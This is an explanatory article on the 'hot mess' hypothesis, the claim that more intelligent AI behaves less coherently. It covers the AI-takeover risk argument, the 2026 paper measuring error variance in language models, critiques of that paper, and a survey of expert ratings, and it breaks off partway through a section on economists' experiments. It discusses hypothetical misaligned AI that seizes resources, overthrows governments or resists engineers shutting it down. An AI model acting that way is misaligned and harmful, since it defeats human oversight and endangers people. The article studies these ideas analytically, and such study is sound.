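# The hot mess hypothesis: do more intelligent systems behave less coherently?

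## What does the hot mess hypothesis claim?

The hot mess hypothesis is a conjecture about how a system's intelligence relates to the consistency of its goals. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine learning researcher then at Google Brain, put it forward in March 2023 in a blog post titled *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. He proposed that as agents become more intelligent they behave less like single-minded pursuers of one goal. They come to resemble people, who want incompatible things, change their minds and undo their own work. ("Hot mess" is American slang for somebody in conspicuous disorder.)

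The hypothesis matters for AI safety because a well-known argument that advanced AI could destroy humanity depends on the opposite assumption, that a very intelligent machine would pursue its goal very consistently. If Sohl-Dickstein is right, advanced AI would still fail, sometimes badly, but its failures would look more like industrial accidents than like competent pursuit of the wrong goal.

### The risk argument and its third step

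Misalignment is a difference between what an AI does or aims at and what its developers intended. Sohl-Dickstein sketches the usual case for treating it as a threat to human survival in four steps:

1. By scaling up and improving AI models, developers will build machines as intelligent as the smartest humans.
2. Further improvement, by developers or by the models themselves, will produce superintelligent machines, much more intelligent than any human or human institution.
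3. Superintelligent machines will be extremely effective at achieving whatever goal their developers programmed or trained into them.
4. If that goal departs even slightly from human values, the outcome will be disastrous.

The standard example is an AI whose owner runs a paperclip company and asks it for as many paperclips as possible. A powerful enough AI works out that the best plan includes overthrowing governments and covering the Earth in paperclip factories. It would reach much the same plan if the owner sold staples, because controlling resources and anybody who might interfere helps with almost any project. Researchers call such widely useful intermediate aims instrumental goals.

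Step 3 combines two properties. An extremely effective machine must be able to work out how to achieve its goals, and it must also be coherent, meaning that it keeps using that ability to pursue the same goal across situations and over time. Intelligence in the ordinary sense covers only the ability. A brilliant machine that tries to make paperclips on Monday and staples on Tuesday is unlikely to conquer the world for the sake of paperclips, because conquest takes a long time and is useful only to an agent that still has the same goal at the end of it.

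Sohl-Dickstein calls this an implicit assumption. This is only partly fair, because people who worry about AI risk have argued for it at length. *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article on Arbital, a website largely about AI alignment, gives the main reason. Inconsistent behaviour wastes things the agent values. Training will tend to remove this waste, as will developers who notice it, or the agent once it can modify itself. After enough optimization of this kind, humans should not expect to predict any particular inconsistency.

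Others found the reasoning suggestive but incomplete. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) concludes that advanced AI will face some pressure to become more coherent, but that nothing guarantees this result. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, which Sohl-Dickstein cites, adds that the strength of this pressure and the amount of coherence a disaster would require are both empirical questions. Sohl-Dickstein goes much further, suspecting that AI becomes less coherent as it becomes more intelligent.

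### Goals, utility functions and coherent behaviour

Here, a goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour tends to bring about. Most agents have several goals and must trade them off. The standard way to represent these trade-offs is a utility function, which assigns each possible outcome a number, called its utility, that is higher for outcomes the agent prefers. An agent maximizes its utility function if it always picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the action's possible outcomes, weighted by how probable the agent thinks each one is.

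Arbital gives an example of an agent that no utility function fits. A traveller in Berkeley pays $50 for a taxi to San Francisco because she prefers San Francisco. She then pays $50 to go on to San Jose, which she prefers to San Francisco, and another $50 to return to Berkeley, which she prefers to San Jose. Each ride makes sense on its own, but after three of them she is back where she began, $150 poorer and perhaps ready to set off again. A utility function would have to give San Francisco a higher number than Berkeley, San Jose a higher number than San Francisco, and Berkeley a higher number than San Jose, which is impossible.

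A coherent traveller might rank San Francisco first, Berkeley second and San Jose last. She pays $50 once, gets out in San Francisco and stays there.

Coherence in this sense puts no limit on what an agent may want. The traveller could just as coherently prefer San Jose, and a perfectly coherent machine could prefer a planet of paperclips. The agent also doesn't need to have any numbers in mind. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an essay written for Arbital, describes a hospital administrator who might refuse to put a price on a human life. If he spends his budget to save as many lives as possible, his decisions will still fit some constant price per life (except where an option is too large for his budget), and an observer could work out that price from the accounts. Coherence is therefore a property of behaviour, the degree to which an agent's actions can be explained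 as the pursuit of one consistent set of goals.

It is a matter of degree because no physical system can compute the best action every time. Grace imagines a spectrum that starts with a thermostat, then a thermostat that also works the windows, and much further along, a system that upgrades the house, buys research and builds a mining empire, all to keep one room at 68 degrees. She thinks humans may not be very far along this spectrum. She also describes AI systems that would stop well short of the mining empire. Such a system might behave like someone trying to make Walmart profitable, using strategic plans and business forecasts but never considering manipulating everybody's brains, because its designers didn't give it that pattern of behaviour.

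Sohl-Dickstein uses "supercoherence" to mean behaviour much more coherent than that of any human or human institution, the level of coherence he thinks should frighten people. In his reading, step 3 requires machines to become supercoherent more or less automatically as they become superintelligent.

### The hypothesis and its three claims

He states the alternative in one sentence: "The more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behavior tends to be."

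A misaligned AI could be supercoherent or incoherent. A supercoherent AI narrowly pursues the wrong goal. It may seem cooperative until its goal and human interests diverge, so its developers may get no warning. An incoherent AI pursues no consistent goal, and Sohl-Dickstein expects its faults to be obvious at every stage of development. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), which tested the hypothesis with measurements rather than opinions, gives the example of an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the reactor melts down. The meltdown could kill many people, but causing it was not the AI's goal, so the AI would have no reason to resist engineers who came to shut the reactor off.

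Sohl-Dickstein's post contains three separate claims, and evidence for one of them may leave the others untouched.

The broadest claim is that more intelligent systems are less coherent, across animals, people, organizations and machines. Sohl-Dickstein supported this with a small survey of scientists he knew.

In a footnote, Sohl-Dickstein makes a narrower claim about the make-up of an AI's errors, and the later research grew out of it. When an AI attempts the same task many times, its statistical bias is the part of its error that repeats from attempt to attempt, and its variance is the part that changes. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too heavy has a bias, while one that reads too heavy one day and too light the next has variance. Sohl-Dickstein predicts that variance will dominate in a superintelligent machine, and that its departures from what people want will point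 in no consistent direction. In the usual story of misaligned superintelligence, bias dominates, because the machine reliably pursues some other goal.

He concludes from these that a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI is less likely than many researchers fear. He considers other AI disasters at least as plausible, including a world war in which all sides use AI to aim weapons of mass destruction at civilians, and a state that orders a well-aligned superintelligence to keep everyone compliant forever. He also asks readers not to take the post as an argument against work on alignment.

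The claim about errors can hold for a system even when the broad claim about intelligence fails. Suppose a future model completes 999 of every 1,000 long projects exactly as its users wanted, and its occasional failures follow no pattern. Its errors are nearly all variance, as the footnote predicts. Yet one consistent set of goals explains almost everything it does, so it is far more coherent than any person, contrary to the broad claim. Sohl-Dickstein now seems to expect something like this. In a 2026 reply to a critic, he wrote that as models get smarter they should act more like optimizers of the outcomes they were trained to achieve, and that the open question is what their failures will look like. That comes close to giving up the broad claim for trained AI systems while keeping the claim about errors.

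The conclusion about catastrophe depends on a further premise, that an AI must be highly coherent to do catastrophic harm, which neither the broad claim nor the footnote provides. Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 post includes a reason to doubt this premise. He grants that an entity could become less coherent and still get better at achieving its objectives if its raw abilities grew fast enough.

Hägele and colleagues also draw a narrower conclusion than the post did. They expect less trouble from AI that coherently pursues goals nobody trained into it, but they still see a problem with AI that coherently pursues badly chosen goals its developers did train into it. That problem comes from goal misspecification, which means training a system towards an objective that differs from the intended one, and they think the field should give it relatively more attention.

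### A strong version and a weak one

In Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 wording, the hypothesis is that coherence falls as intelligence rises. A weaker version is only that coherence does not reliably rise with intelligence. Hägele and colleagues reach the weaker conclusion in their paper, writing, "Smarter AI models are not consistently more coherent." They use "coherence" narrowly, to mean the consistency of a model's errors.

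The weak version is enough to invalidate the inference in step 3. If greater intelligence does not bring coherence with it, anyone who predicts a supercoherent machine has to name another cause. For example, developers might deliberately train for coherence because customers will pay for AI that can stick to a long job. So the weak version removes one reason to expect catastrophe but gives no positive reason to expect safety.

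The strong version would give such a reason if the trend continues past human intelligence, where nobody has data. Sohl-Dickstein acknowledges that it may not, because a sufficiently intelligent entity might examine its own behaviour and use its intelligence to become more coherent, as people perhaps do when they found an organization with a mission. He suggests watching for intelligence and coherence starting to rise together, which he would treat as a warning sign that the more frightening kind of misalignment was coming.

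### From blog post to paper

Sohl-Dickstein published the post on 9 March 2023. He described his survey as a pilot and asked for experiments that measure coherence instead of relying on people's opinions about it.

In the summer of 2025, researchers in the first Anthropic Fellows Program, run by the AI company Anthropic, studied this in language models. Sohl-Dickstein had joined Anthropic by then. Alexander Hägele, Aryo Pradipta Gema, Henry Sleight, Ethan Perez and Sohl-Dickstein published the paper on 30 January 2026. Anthropic summarised it on its alignment blog in February, and the authors presented it at ICLR 2026, one of the main machine learning conferences. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models from the Chinese company Alibaba. These counted as frontier models in the summer of 2025, but newer ones have long since overtaken them.

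The paper's central measure is the share of a model's total error that comes from variance, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. The first version called this simply "incoherence". Within days of the blog summary, a critic writing as RobertM objected in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that this technical meaning and the everyday one were being conflated. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argued instead that the experiments were compatible with other conclusions. One of the paper's authors conceded that the word "incoherence" had caused a lot of confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment. Sohl-Dickstein defended the findings but agreed that parts of the summary were sloppy and took the blame for the haste.

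The revised version of *The Hot Mess of AI* now calls its measure "error-incoherence", and the revised conference abstract uses the same term without the hyphen. The new name fits the 2023 footnote better than it fits the headline. Error-incoherence describes the make-up of a model's errors, but not how many errors the model makes or how consistent it is when it succeeds.

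## Why might greater intelligence bring less coherent behaviour?

The 2023 post and the 2026 paper both give reasons to expect something like the hot mess hypothesis to be true, but neither offers a full theory. Hägele and colleagues write that they did not investigate the mechanisms and have only "motivating observations". The reasons concern how many things an intelligent system can do, what kind of system a language model is, and how small errors build up over a long task. Critics reply that developers work hard to keep AI on task because customers want it to finish the job.

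### A wider range of actions

Sohl-Dickstein starts from the idea that complex systems are harder to control than simple ones. He calls requiring a system to act only in pursuit of one goal "an extremely strong constraint on its behavior", and he expects it to become harder to satisfy as the system becomes more intelligent and so more complex.

A counting argument makes this plausible. A thermostat distinguishes two situations, too cold and too warm, and has two actions, heating on and heating off. It could follow any of four rules, one of which keeps the room comfortable. A system with 20 situations and ten actions in each could follow any of 100 billion billion rules. If each situation has a single best action for a given goal, only one of those rules always serves the goal.

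However, a system doesn't have to handle each situation separately. A chess program can face far more positions than anybody could list, but one procedure, searching ahead for moves that lead towards checkmate, covers them all. *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, a November 2023 essay by Nate Soares, gives the example of a chess program that wins however its opponent plays, and so is reliably steering the board towards checkmate. Complexity therefore threatens coherence mainly when a system gains new abilities as separate habits, without a general method for choosing among them.

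It is also unclear how strong the constraint is. Grace (2021) discusses an objection from Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. Shah objects that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. A creature twitching on the ground may want exactly that series of twitches, and the traveller who spent $150 on taxis to end up back in Berkeley may have wanted a tour of the Bay Area. If goals can be this peculiar, every system pursues a single goal and the constraint rules out no behaviour.

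Grace replies that coherence depends on what happens inside an agent as well as on its behaviour. She imagines two couples in parked cars, one happy to be there and the other stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settle their argument. If she is right, the complexity argument is best understood as a claim about internal conflict, because an agent with more drives and habits has more pairs that can conflict.

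Readers of the 2023 post suggested a variant, in which a more intelligent agent can think of more courses of action and so has more trouble picking the best one. As intelligence increases, an agent's best possible performance therefore grows faster than its typical performance. Suppose a simple agent could score 10 points at some task and usually scores 9, while a more intelligent one could score 100 and usually scores 70. The more intelligent agent achieves far more, but it also falls much further short of what it could do, and that shortfall looks like incoherence. Similarly, a person who runs the heating with the window open seems scatterbrained, but a thermostat in the same room does not, because it could never have closed the window.

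This may well explain why capable agents look messy, but it gives no reason to think that they get worse at reaching their goals or that their mistakes vary from one attempt to the next. The person might, for example, leave the same window open every day.

### Language models as dynamical systems

A dynamical system is anything with a state that changes over time according to a rule. A pendulum's state is its angle and speed, and the laws of motion determine how both change. For a language model, the state is the text so far. The model computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, the software picks one at random using those probabilities, and the lengthened text becomes the new state. Repeating this thousands of times traces a path, or trajectory, through the space of possible texts. If the model is operating a computer, the state also includes the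 files it has changed.

This procedure doesn't force the trajectory to lead towards a goal. Hägele and colleagues contrast dynamical systems in general with optimizers, which keep lowering a fixed "loss", a number that measures how far the system is from its goal. A marble settling at the bottom of a bowl behaves like an optimizer because it keeps losing energy until it stops. A planet on a repeating orbit returns to exactly the state it started in, so its motion can't keep lowering any such number.

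Training a model with an optimizer doesn't make the model an optimizer. Sohl-Dickstein gives two reasons in a footnote to the 2023 post. First, people use trained models in new contexts where the training objective no longer applies. For example, people rarely use a chatbot just to predict the next word of a web page. Second, reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards by trial and error, usually has no fixed objective even during training. Many of these methods train two models together, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how good they are, so each model's objective changes as the other learns.

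Hägele and colleagues also claim that the optimizers of a fixed loss have "measure zero" among all dynamical systems. Measure generalizes length, area and volume. A line on a sheet of paper contains infinitely many points but has no area, so its measure is zero. An infinitely sharp dart that lands at random on the paper has no chance of hitting the line.

A small example shows where the zero comes from. Take a system whose state is two numbers, x and y, which change at these rates:

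- rate of change of x = ax + by
- rate of change of y = cx + dy

Four constants, a, b, c and d, define the rule. The system follows the steepest path down a fixed loss only if b and c are exactly equal, and the chance of that is zero if we pick the constants at random from a continuous range. (If b = 1, c = −1, and a and d are zero, the state circles for ever, like the planet.) A system of this kind with 100 variables must satisfy 4,950 such equalities. Hägele and colleagues add in their blog post that the number of constraints needed for steady progress towards a goal often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

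The measure-zero result depends on a strict definition of an optimizer, though. If a system only has to get closer to its target at every moment, by any route, then one that qualifies will usually still qualify after a slight change to its constants, and such systems no longer have measure zero. When the constants are drawn at random from a bell curve centred on zero, half of all one-variable systems qualify and about 15% of two-variable ones. Extra dimensions do make such systems rarer, as Hägele and colleagues' argument requires, but that is a much weaker result than measure zero.

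In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM calls the measure-zero claim vacuous and presents a rebuttal written by Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model. Claude wrote that systems that produce grammatical English or do arithmetic also have measure zero. By the same reasoning, nobody should expect a language model to write a coherent paragraph. But training is a directed search for systems that do useful things, rather than a random selection.

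Sohl-Dickstein replied that Claude's response was correct "and is the point". Almost every interesting property of a dynamical system has measure zero, and developers nearly always have to work hard to get it.

This makes the argument defensible but much weaker. Coherence is unlikely to arise by chance, but so is any other useful property, including having the right goal. The claim about errors therefore depends on which of the two training produces first. If a model becomes an effective optimizer before it settles on the right goal, it will competently pursue a wrong one. If the right goal comes first, the model's failures will mostly be lapses in pursuing it. The measure-zero argument doesn't show which to expect, because both properties have measure zero.

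A commenter on RobertM's critique argued that a capable model with the wrong goal should fail consistently, because it can work out the best way to pursue that goal and usually has no reason to do anything else. A model that picked a new goal for each attempt would also be liable to lose its goal halfway through, and would then behave erratically despite its abilities.

### Errors that add up

The other observation in the paper is that variance typically accumulates along a trajectory unless something corrects it. For example, suppose a man trying to stay on a chalk mark stumbles one metre to the left or right with equal probability at every step. His average position over many attempts is on the mark, but the individual attempts spread out. After n steps, the variance of his position is n square metres and his typical distance from the mark is √n metres, which is 10 metres after 100 steps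 and 100 metres after 10,000.

If he moves a tenth of the way back to the mark before each stumble, his typical distance from it soon stops growing and stays at about 2.3 metres.

Mistakes in reasoning are easier to correct than mistakes in action. A model can recheck its reasoning, and a user can combine several independent answers (ensembling), which lowered variance in the paper's tests. But a model that has sent an email or deleted a database may be unable to undo it.

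Accumulation alone doesn't increase variance's share of the error. Suppose the man walks on a slight slope without correcting for it, so each step also carries him 0.1 metres to the right. This systematic error, or bias, grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the random spread grows only with its square root. Total error is the square of the bias plus the variance. After 100 steps, the squared bias and the variance are both 100 square metres. After 10,000 steps, the squared bias is a million square metres and the variance is 10,000, so error-incoherence has fallen from 50% to about 1%.

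If long tasks raise error-incoherence, there must be another explanation. A model's systematic errors might be tiny or cancel out, or the model might correct them better than it corrects random ones. Random differences might also grow faster than in a simple random walk. This seems plausible for language models, since an early choice of approach can affect everything that follows.

Self-correction makes an agent pursue its target more consistently, even if the target is wrong. Suppose the man is back on level ground but mistakes a spot five metres away for his mark and keeps correcting towards it. His variance is still about 5 square metres, but his squared bias is now 25 square metres, so his error-incoherence is about 17%.

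*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* (2026) proposes forgetting as a different cause of inconsistency in long tasks. A model reads an important instruction at the start and loses track of it over thousands of tokens of other work. The post's author often sees this when coding with Claude, and expects it to account for most of the incoherence in the hot mess paper. The author proposes testing this by taking cases where a model failed and restating the instruction just before the decision that went wrong. If the model now decides correctly, it had lost track of the instruction, and developers might fix the problem with reminders.

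### Pressure from training and customers

Developers can try to fix all of these difficulties. Soares argues that finishing long tasks and behaving as though one wants things are more or less the same ability. Long projects keep running into obstacles, and an agent that switched to a new target at each one would never finish. Training an AI for long tasks therefore means training it to keep returning to the same target.

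Soares adds that a system's goal need not be the one its developers intended. For example, evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans came to want good meals and friends who admire them, and they invented birth control to have fewer children.

Grace adds competition to the pressures from training and self-modification that Arbital described, because coherent agents have some advantage over incoherent ones. RobertM points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are already working hard to build systems that reliably solve very hard problems over long periods. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* predicts that untangling the mess inside an AI to direct it will also make it more capable, because a tangled mind is error-prone and sometimes works against itself.

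Nobody knows how strong these pressures are. Grace notes that humans are still not coherent after hundreds of thousands of years, but she is wary of inferring much from this because well-designed computers can do things that took humans that long to achieve. In *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a writer named Jakub imagines Sohl-Dickstein objecting that goal-directed systems will take hard, deliberate work to build. Jakub answers that AI might help with the work. In any case, the difficulty would affect how soon such systems arrive more than whether they do.

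Sohl-Dickstein's actual reply to RobertM is better. He says the companies are reducing total error but are not putting meaningful pressure on how it divides into bias and variance. Suppose training cuts a model's error from 100 units to 10. The remaining error could be nine units of variance and one of squared bias, or the reverse, and a company that looks only at the total would be equally pleased with either.

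This is true, but training to reduce total error can still change the split between bias and variance, because it will remove whichever errors are easier to remove. If long tasks reward self-correction, variance may fall first. And if the training objective is itself wrong, training won't remove the resulting bias, because the biased behaviour earns the reward. Hägele and colleagues accept this last point and worry that bias from goal misspecification would come to dominate the error as models improve, though they believe their own tasks had no meaningful misspecification.

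With a well-chosen objective, theory doesn't settle which component shrinks faster. RobertM expects both to fall as models become more powerful but isn't confident about which will fall faster. The answer depends on the slope of the ground, the size of the stumbles and the strength of the correction, and on how each changes with more capable models and longer tasks. Hägele and colleagues tested part of this by training small models to imitate an optimizer with a known goal. For full-sized language models, researchers have to run the same tasks many times and check whether the models fail in the same way.

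## What did the survey of animals, people, organizations and AI models find?

Before anyone measured language models to test the hypothesis, the evidence for it came from the small survey in the 2023 post. Sohl-Dickstein asked one group of scientists to rank 60 living things, organizations and AI models by intelligence, and another group to rank them by coherence. The more intelligent the first group thought something was, the less coherent the second group tended to think it.

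The survey concerns the broadest of his three claims, that more intelligent systems of every kind are less coherent. He asked for opinions because neither intelligence nor coherence has an agreed, measurable definition. He also thought opinions were appropriate because the argument that superintelligence leads to disaster relies on the same loose concepts.

### How the survey worked

Fourteen people filled 15 roles, with one person filling two. All had or were working towards a PhD, and all had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or, most commonly, both. They were volunteers whom Sohl-Dickstein knew personally, and they answered by email or chat.

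Four of them wrote one list each, covering well-known machine learning models of varying capability, non-human organisms, well-known people of varying intelligence, and institutions such as corporations, governments and non-profits. The entries included an oak tree, an ant, the US Congress, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo.

Five people then ranked all 60 entries by intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein asked them to judge capability rather than competence, and to ignore, as far as they could, how effectively an entity uses its intelligence. Two equally brilliant people should therefore rank the same, even if one accomplishes little.

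Six other people ranked the same entries by coherence. He phrased their question in three ways, hoping to make it clearer: how well the entity's behaviour can be explained as optimizing "a single fixed utility function", how well it fits a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoids being a self-sabotaging "hot mess". For AI models, he asked them to consider the model's behaviour in use rather than during training.

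To reduce bias, he didn't tell the participants his hypothesis, and he had them write the lists so that he couldn't pick convenient examples. Each rater received the entries in a random order. Nobody ranked both qualities, so no rater could adjust one ranking to fit a theory about the other. He promised to keep the people on the list anonymous so that raters would be honest about them, but he did reveal that one was Elon Musk.

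The participant who wrote the list of people felt uncomfortable naming anybody widely considered stupid, so the list ran from roughly average intelligence upwards. It also included some fictional characters, and before the ranking began, Sohl-Dickstein decided to analyse them separately. Their rankings were too noisy to interpret. Some raters grouped the characters with real people, while others gave them the lowest possible intelligence or put them among the organizations.

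### The results

Sohl-Dickstein averaged each entity's positions across the raters and plotted average intelligence against average coherence. Entities judged more intelligent tended to be judged less coherent within each of the three groups: living creatures (including humans), organizations and AI models. His text gives no correlation coefficients. One reader, summarizing the results, called the relationship strong for living creatures and AI models and moderate for organizations.

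He didn't plot humans separately, but a reader who looked at the human ratings alone thought they gave the hypothesis little support. This may be because the list covered only the upper half of the range, but it also suggests that the trend among living creatures comes mainly from differences between species. Raters find people less coherent than ants, but they may not find clever people less coherent than ordinary ones.

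When Sohl-Dickstein plotted all the entries together, the groups were offset from one another. At the same estimated intelligence, raters considered AI models far less coherent than living creatures. He thinks this reflects badly on the models, which were rated about as incoherent as humans but much less intelligent, and he already considers humans horribly incoherent. Evolution might explain the difference, since extra intelligence persists in a species only if the animals use it to survive and reproduce. He adds that evolution doesn't always favour coherence. A peacock's tail helps its owner compete for mates, but such traits can leave the whole species worse off.

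He also considers the possibility that organizations really are more coherent than individuals, because their internal rules direct many people towards one goal. If so, AI developers might do better to build frameworks in which many models work together than to make each model more powerful.

He acknowledges that these comparisons between groups are shaky. At least one rater placed every organization above every individual human in intelligence because organizations are made of humans and the rater saw no other way to compare them. According to a reader who went through the results, only two of the five intelligence raters placed GPT-3 above an oak tree. GPT-3 could write essays and simple computer programs, so the other three were presumably using a different idea of intelligence, perhaps one that counts only living things.

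The raters agreed fairly well about intelligence, even across groups, but disagreed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein thinks the negative relationship between intelligence and coherence holds despite this disagreement, because the error bars on the averages were smaller than the effect. But he says the disagreement should make people suspicious about what the coherence question measured.

How much the raters' disagreement matters depends on its cause. If they were all answering the same question carelessly, their mistakes would make a real relationship harder to detect but would be unlikely to create a false one. It would be a bigger problem if they were answering different questions. Suppose three of the six took coherence to mean having simple goals and ranked the entries in exactly the reverse order of intelligence, while the other three took it to mean not sabotaging oneself and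 gave rankings unrelated to intelligence. The average would still show coherence falling as intelligence rose, even though half the raters saw no such relationship. Sohl-Dickstein released the anonymized rankings, so anyone can compare each rater's ordering with the intelligence ranking.

### What the raters meant by coherence

The survey collected opinions about behaviour rather than observations of it. The post's subtitle nevertheless says that more intelligent agents behave less coherently. One reader suggested a more accurate description, that people's ratings of intelligence and coherence were inversely correlated.

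Expert opinions can still carry information. Many of the raters worked on machine learning and would have seen language models misbehave. Sohl-Dickstein reports from his own observation that when these models do something unexpected, they are almost never pursuing some other clear goal. Their behavior is usually ill-conceived and depends on details such as the wording of the prompt or the random seed. A rater with similar experience had good reason to rank language models low on coherence. It is less clear what experience would help anyone judge whether ResNet-18, a network that classifies images, has more consistent goals than CLIP, a newer one that matches images with text. Another reader thought nobody surveyed could say what goals ResNet-18 has.

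The three phrasings of the coherence question also differ in meaning. The first two suggest having one simple, well-defined aim, while the third is about internal conflict. Somebody who vows every January to exercise and gives up by February has a simple goal but keeps undermining it. A large company may sell advertising, phones and cloud storage without its divisions getting in each other's way. A rater thinking about simple goals would rate the exerciser as more coherent than the company, and one thinking about self-sabotage would do the opposite.

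One commenter thought the raters had noticed a real effect, and gave Google as an example. The company is far more capable now than when it had fewer than ten employees, but it is probably less coherent, because its parts fall further short of how well they could be coordinated. The commenter added that this can also happen to a person. Someone who learns a textbook's theorems superficially can solve more problems than before, but hasn't connected the new material with the rest of what they know.

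If the survey mainly measured how simple an entity's goals are, its result is much less interesting. It would mean that more intelligent entities have more complicated goals, which few people would dispute. The third step of the risk argument requires a machine that keeps pursuing the same goals, however complicated they are.

The phrase "hot mess" may have made things worse. People normally use it to describe other people, and it doesn't naturally fit an oak tree. The wording could easily have steered raters towards ranking humans near the bottom for coherence, even though they didn't know the hypothesis.

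#### Simple things look coherent

Sohl-Dickstein places a thermostat in the corner of his diagram of intelligence and coherence for machines that are extremely coherent but not intelligent. A thermostat on the wall of an ordinary room seems to pursue one goal consistently. But if a candle is held under it, it switches the heating off even as the room gets cold. Readers of the post argued that a system that only responds to a stimulus appears to pursue a goal only in the narrow range of conditions where that response works.

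One of them imagined an oak in a box with a lever that dispenses water. An oak that needs water won't pull the lever, but a rat might well learn to. If coherence means pursuing a goal by whatever means are available, the rat is more coherent. The oak seems more coherent only because a short description covers nearly everything it does.

Ants are a similar case. They follow scent trails to food, and a misplaced trail can lead them to walk in circles, which is clearly self-defeating. AlphaGo, by contrast, chooses its moves to win at Go. A reader objected that a notion of coherence that ranks an ant above AlphaGo is of little use for thinking about AI risk.

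More intelligent entities also do a greater variety of things, which can look like inconsistency. One reader suggested that this is because they live in more varied environments. Another replied that ants live in far more places than sloths do, and that amoebas live nearly everywhere humans live. The difference therefore has to lie in the behaviour, and humans behave in complicated ways because doing so gives them more power over their surroundings. For example, a commuter who takes the same bus every morning is easier to predict than one who takes the bus, cycles or works from home depending on the weather. Both are consistently trying to get their work done, but the second will manage better during a bus strike.

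Sohl-Dickstein also acknowledges that more intelligent entities may only seem less coherent because people find their goals and plans harder to understand. He writes that crows might be exactly as coherent as sea anemones, but that we understand less of what crows do.

Both explanations predict the result he found, even if intelligence has no effect on coherence. The survey can't distinguish them from the hot mess hypothesis, because every rater judged coherence as an outside observer, based on whatever behaviour came to mind.

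### How the choice of entries could create a correlation

The way organizations were chosen may also have introduced collider bias. People tend to list organizations they have heard of, and an organization may need either intelligence or coherence to become well known. If so, the two qualities will be negatively correlated among famous organizations even if they are unrelated among organizations in general.

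For example, suppose 900 organizations are each scored 1, 2 or 3 for intelligence and 1, 2 or 3 for coherence, and exactly 100 organizations have each of the nine possible combinations. Intelligence and coherence are then unrelated. Now suppose an organization becomes famous only if its two scores add up to at least 4. Six hundred organizations become famous, including those that are intelligent but incoherent and those that are coherent but unintelligent. The 300 with lower totals remain unknown.

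| Intelligence score | Average coherence, all organizations | Coherence scores found among the famous | Average coherence, famous organizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2, 3 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 |

In this example, the correlation between intelligence and coherence is zero among all 900 organizations but −0.5 among the famous ones. Anyone who studied only the famous ones would conclude that intelligence makes organizations less coherent, even though no organization in the example became less coherent because it became more intelligent.

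A developer who improves an AI model wants to know whether it will become more or less coherent. A comparison of famous organizations can't answer that question if fame itself produced the pattern.

The same effect could have influenced the lists of people and AI models, since Sohl-Dickstein asked for well-known examples of both. He asked for "diverse" institutions rather than well-known ones, but participants could still list only those they thought of. The effect is a less convincing explanation for the plants and animals, because people are unlikely to leave a species off a list for behaving incoherently. Extinction could have a similar effect, though, since a species that is both unintelligent and self-defeating is unlikely to survive. How much of the survey's result comes from selection is unknown. Finding out would require ratings of obscure organizations as well as famous ones.

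### How to do it better

Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey's results suggestive rather than definitive. He notes that they combine the subjective judgements of a small group of people with similar backgrounds, and he suggests many ways to improve the survey.

Most importantly, he would define coherence more precisely and give different raters different definitions, to see how the relationship changes. This would show whether the result depends on raters taking coherence to mean simplicity. He would also recruit a broader pool of raters, collect more entries, and publish the hypotheses and statistical tests in advance.

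He would replace the sorting task with paired comparisons, such as whether an ostrich or an ant is smarter. He could then convert the answers into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. Raters could stick to things they know about. The gap between two scores would also predict what proportion of raters would choose one entity over the other, whereas in the original rankings the gap between tenth and eleventh place could be tiny or enormous.

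Sohl-Dickstein also suggests asking about other attributes, including how much damage an entity can do. That would help address RobertM's objection, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, that coherence as these raters understood it has nothing to do with an agent's ability to harm other agents. For example, Congress ranked near the bottom for coherence, but it passes laws that everyone has to obey.

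Sohl-Dickstein thinks it would be even better to replace opinions with measurements. For intelligence, he proposes using the computing power used to train an AI model or its number of parameters, IQ for humans, and the encephalization quotient for other animals, which compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body.

Coherence is harder to measure, and he thinks finding good measures would be a major research contribution. For AI models, he suggests testing whether performance stays the same when researchers slightly change the task or the random seed used in training. For living things and organizations, he suggests estimating how much of a scarce resource, such as food, time or money, goes to activities that don't directly serve survival and reproduction or the organization's mission. A charity that spent 30% of its staff time on internal disputes would get an incoherence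 score of at least 0.3.

That requires awkward decisions, such as whether a young animal's play contributes to its survival or whether the time a charity spends on fundraising counts as part of its mission. The measure also assumes that researchers already know the entity's goal. An organization that efficiently pursued an unofficial goal, such as enriching its directors, would score as incoherent when it was in fact misaligned with its stated mission.

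Hägele and colleagues later measured consistency in AI models directly, but they also reprinted the survey as supporting evidence, which RobertM called "unserious". They relabelled the survey's inverted coherence ranks "error-incoherence", although nobody had asked the raters how much of an entity's error comes from variance.

### Do more capable people choose more consistently?

Economists have measured one kind of coherence in humans using people's choices rather than opinions about how coherent they are. *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2013) tested whether people's choices fit any utility function. The participants were 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands.

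Each participant made 25 choices on a computer. In each round, they divided points between two accounts, x and y, knowing that the computer would pick one account with equal probability and count only the points in it. The exchange rate between the accounts changed from round to round. At the end, the computer chose one round and paid the participant €0.25 for each point earned in it.

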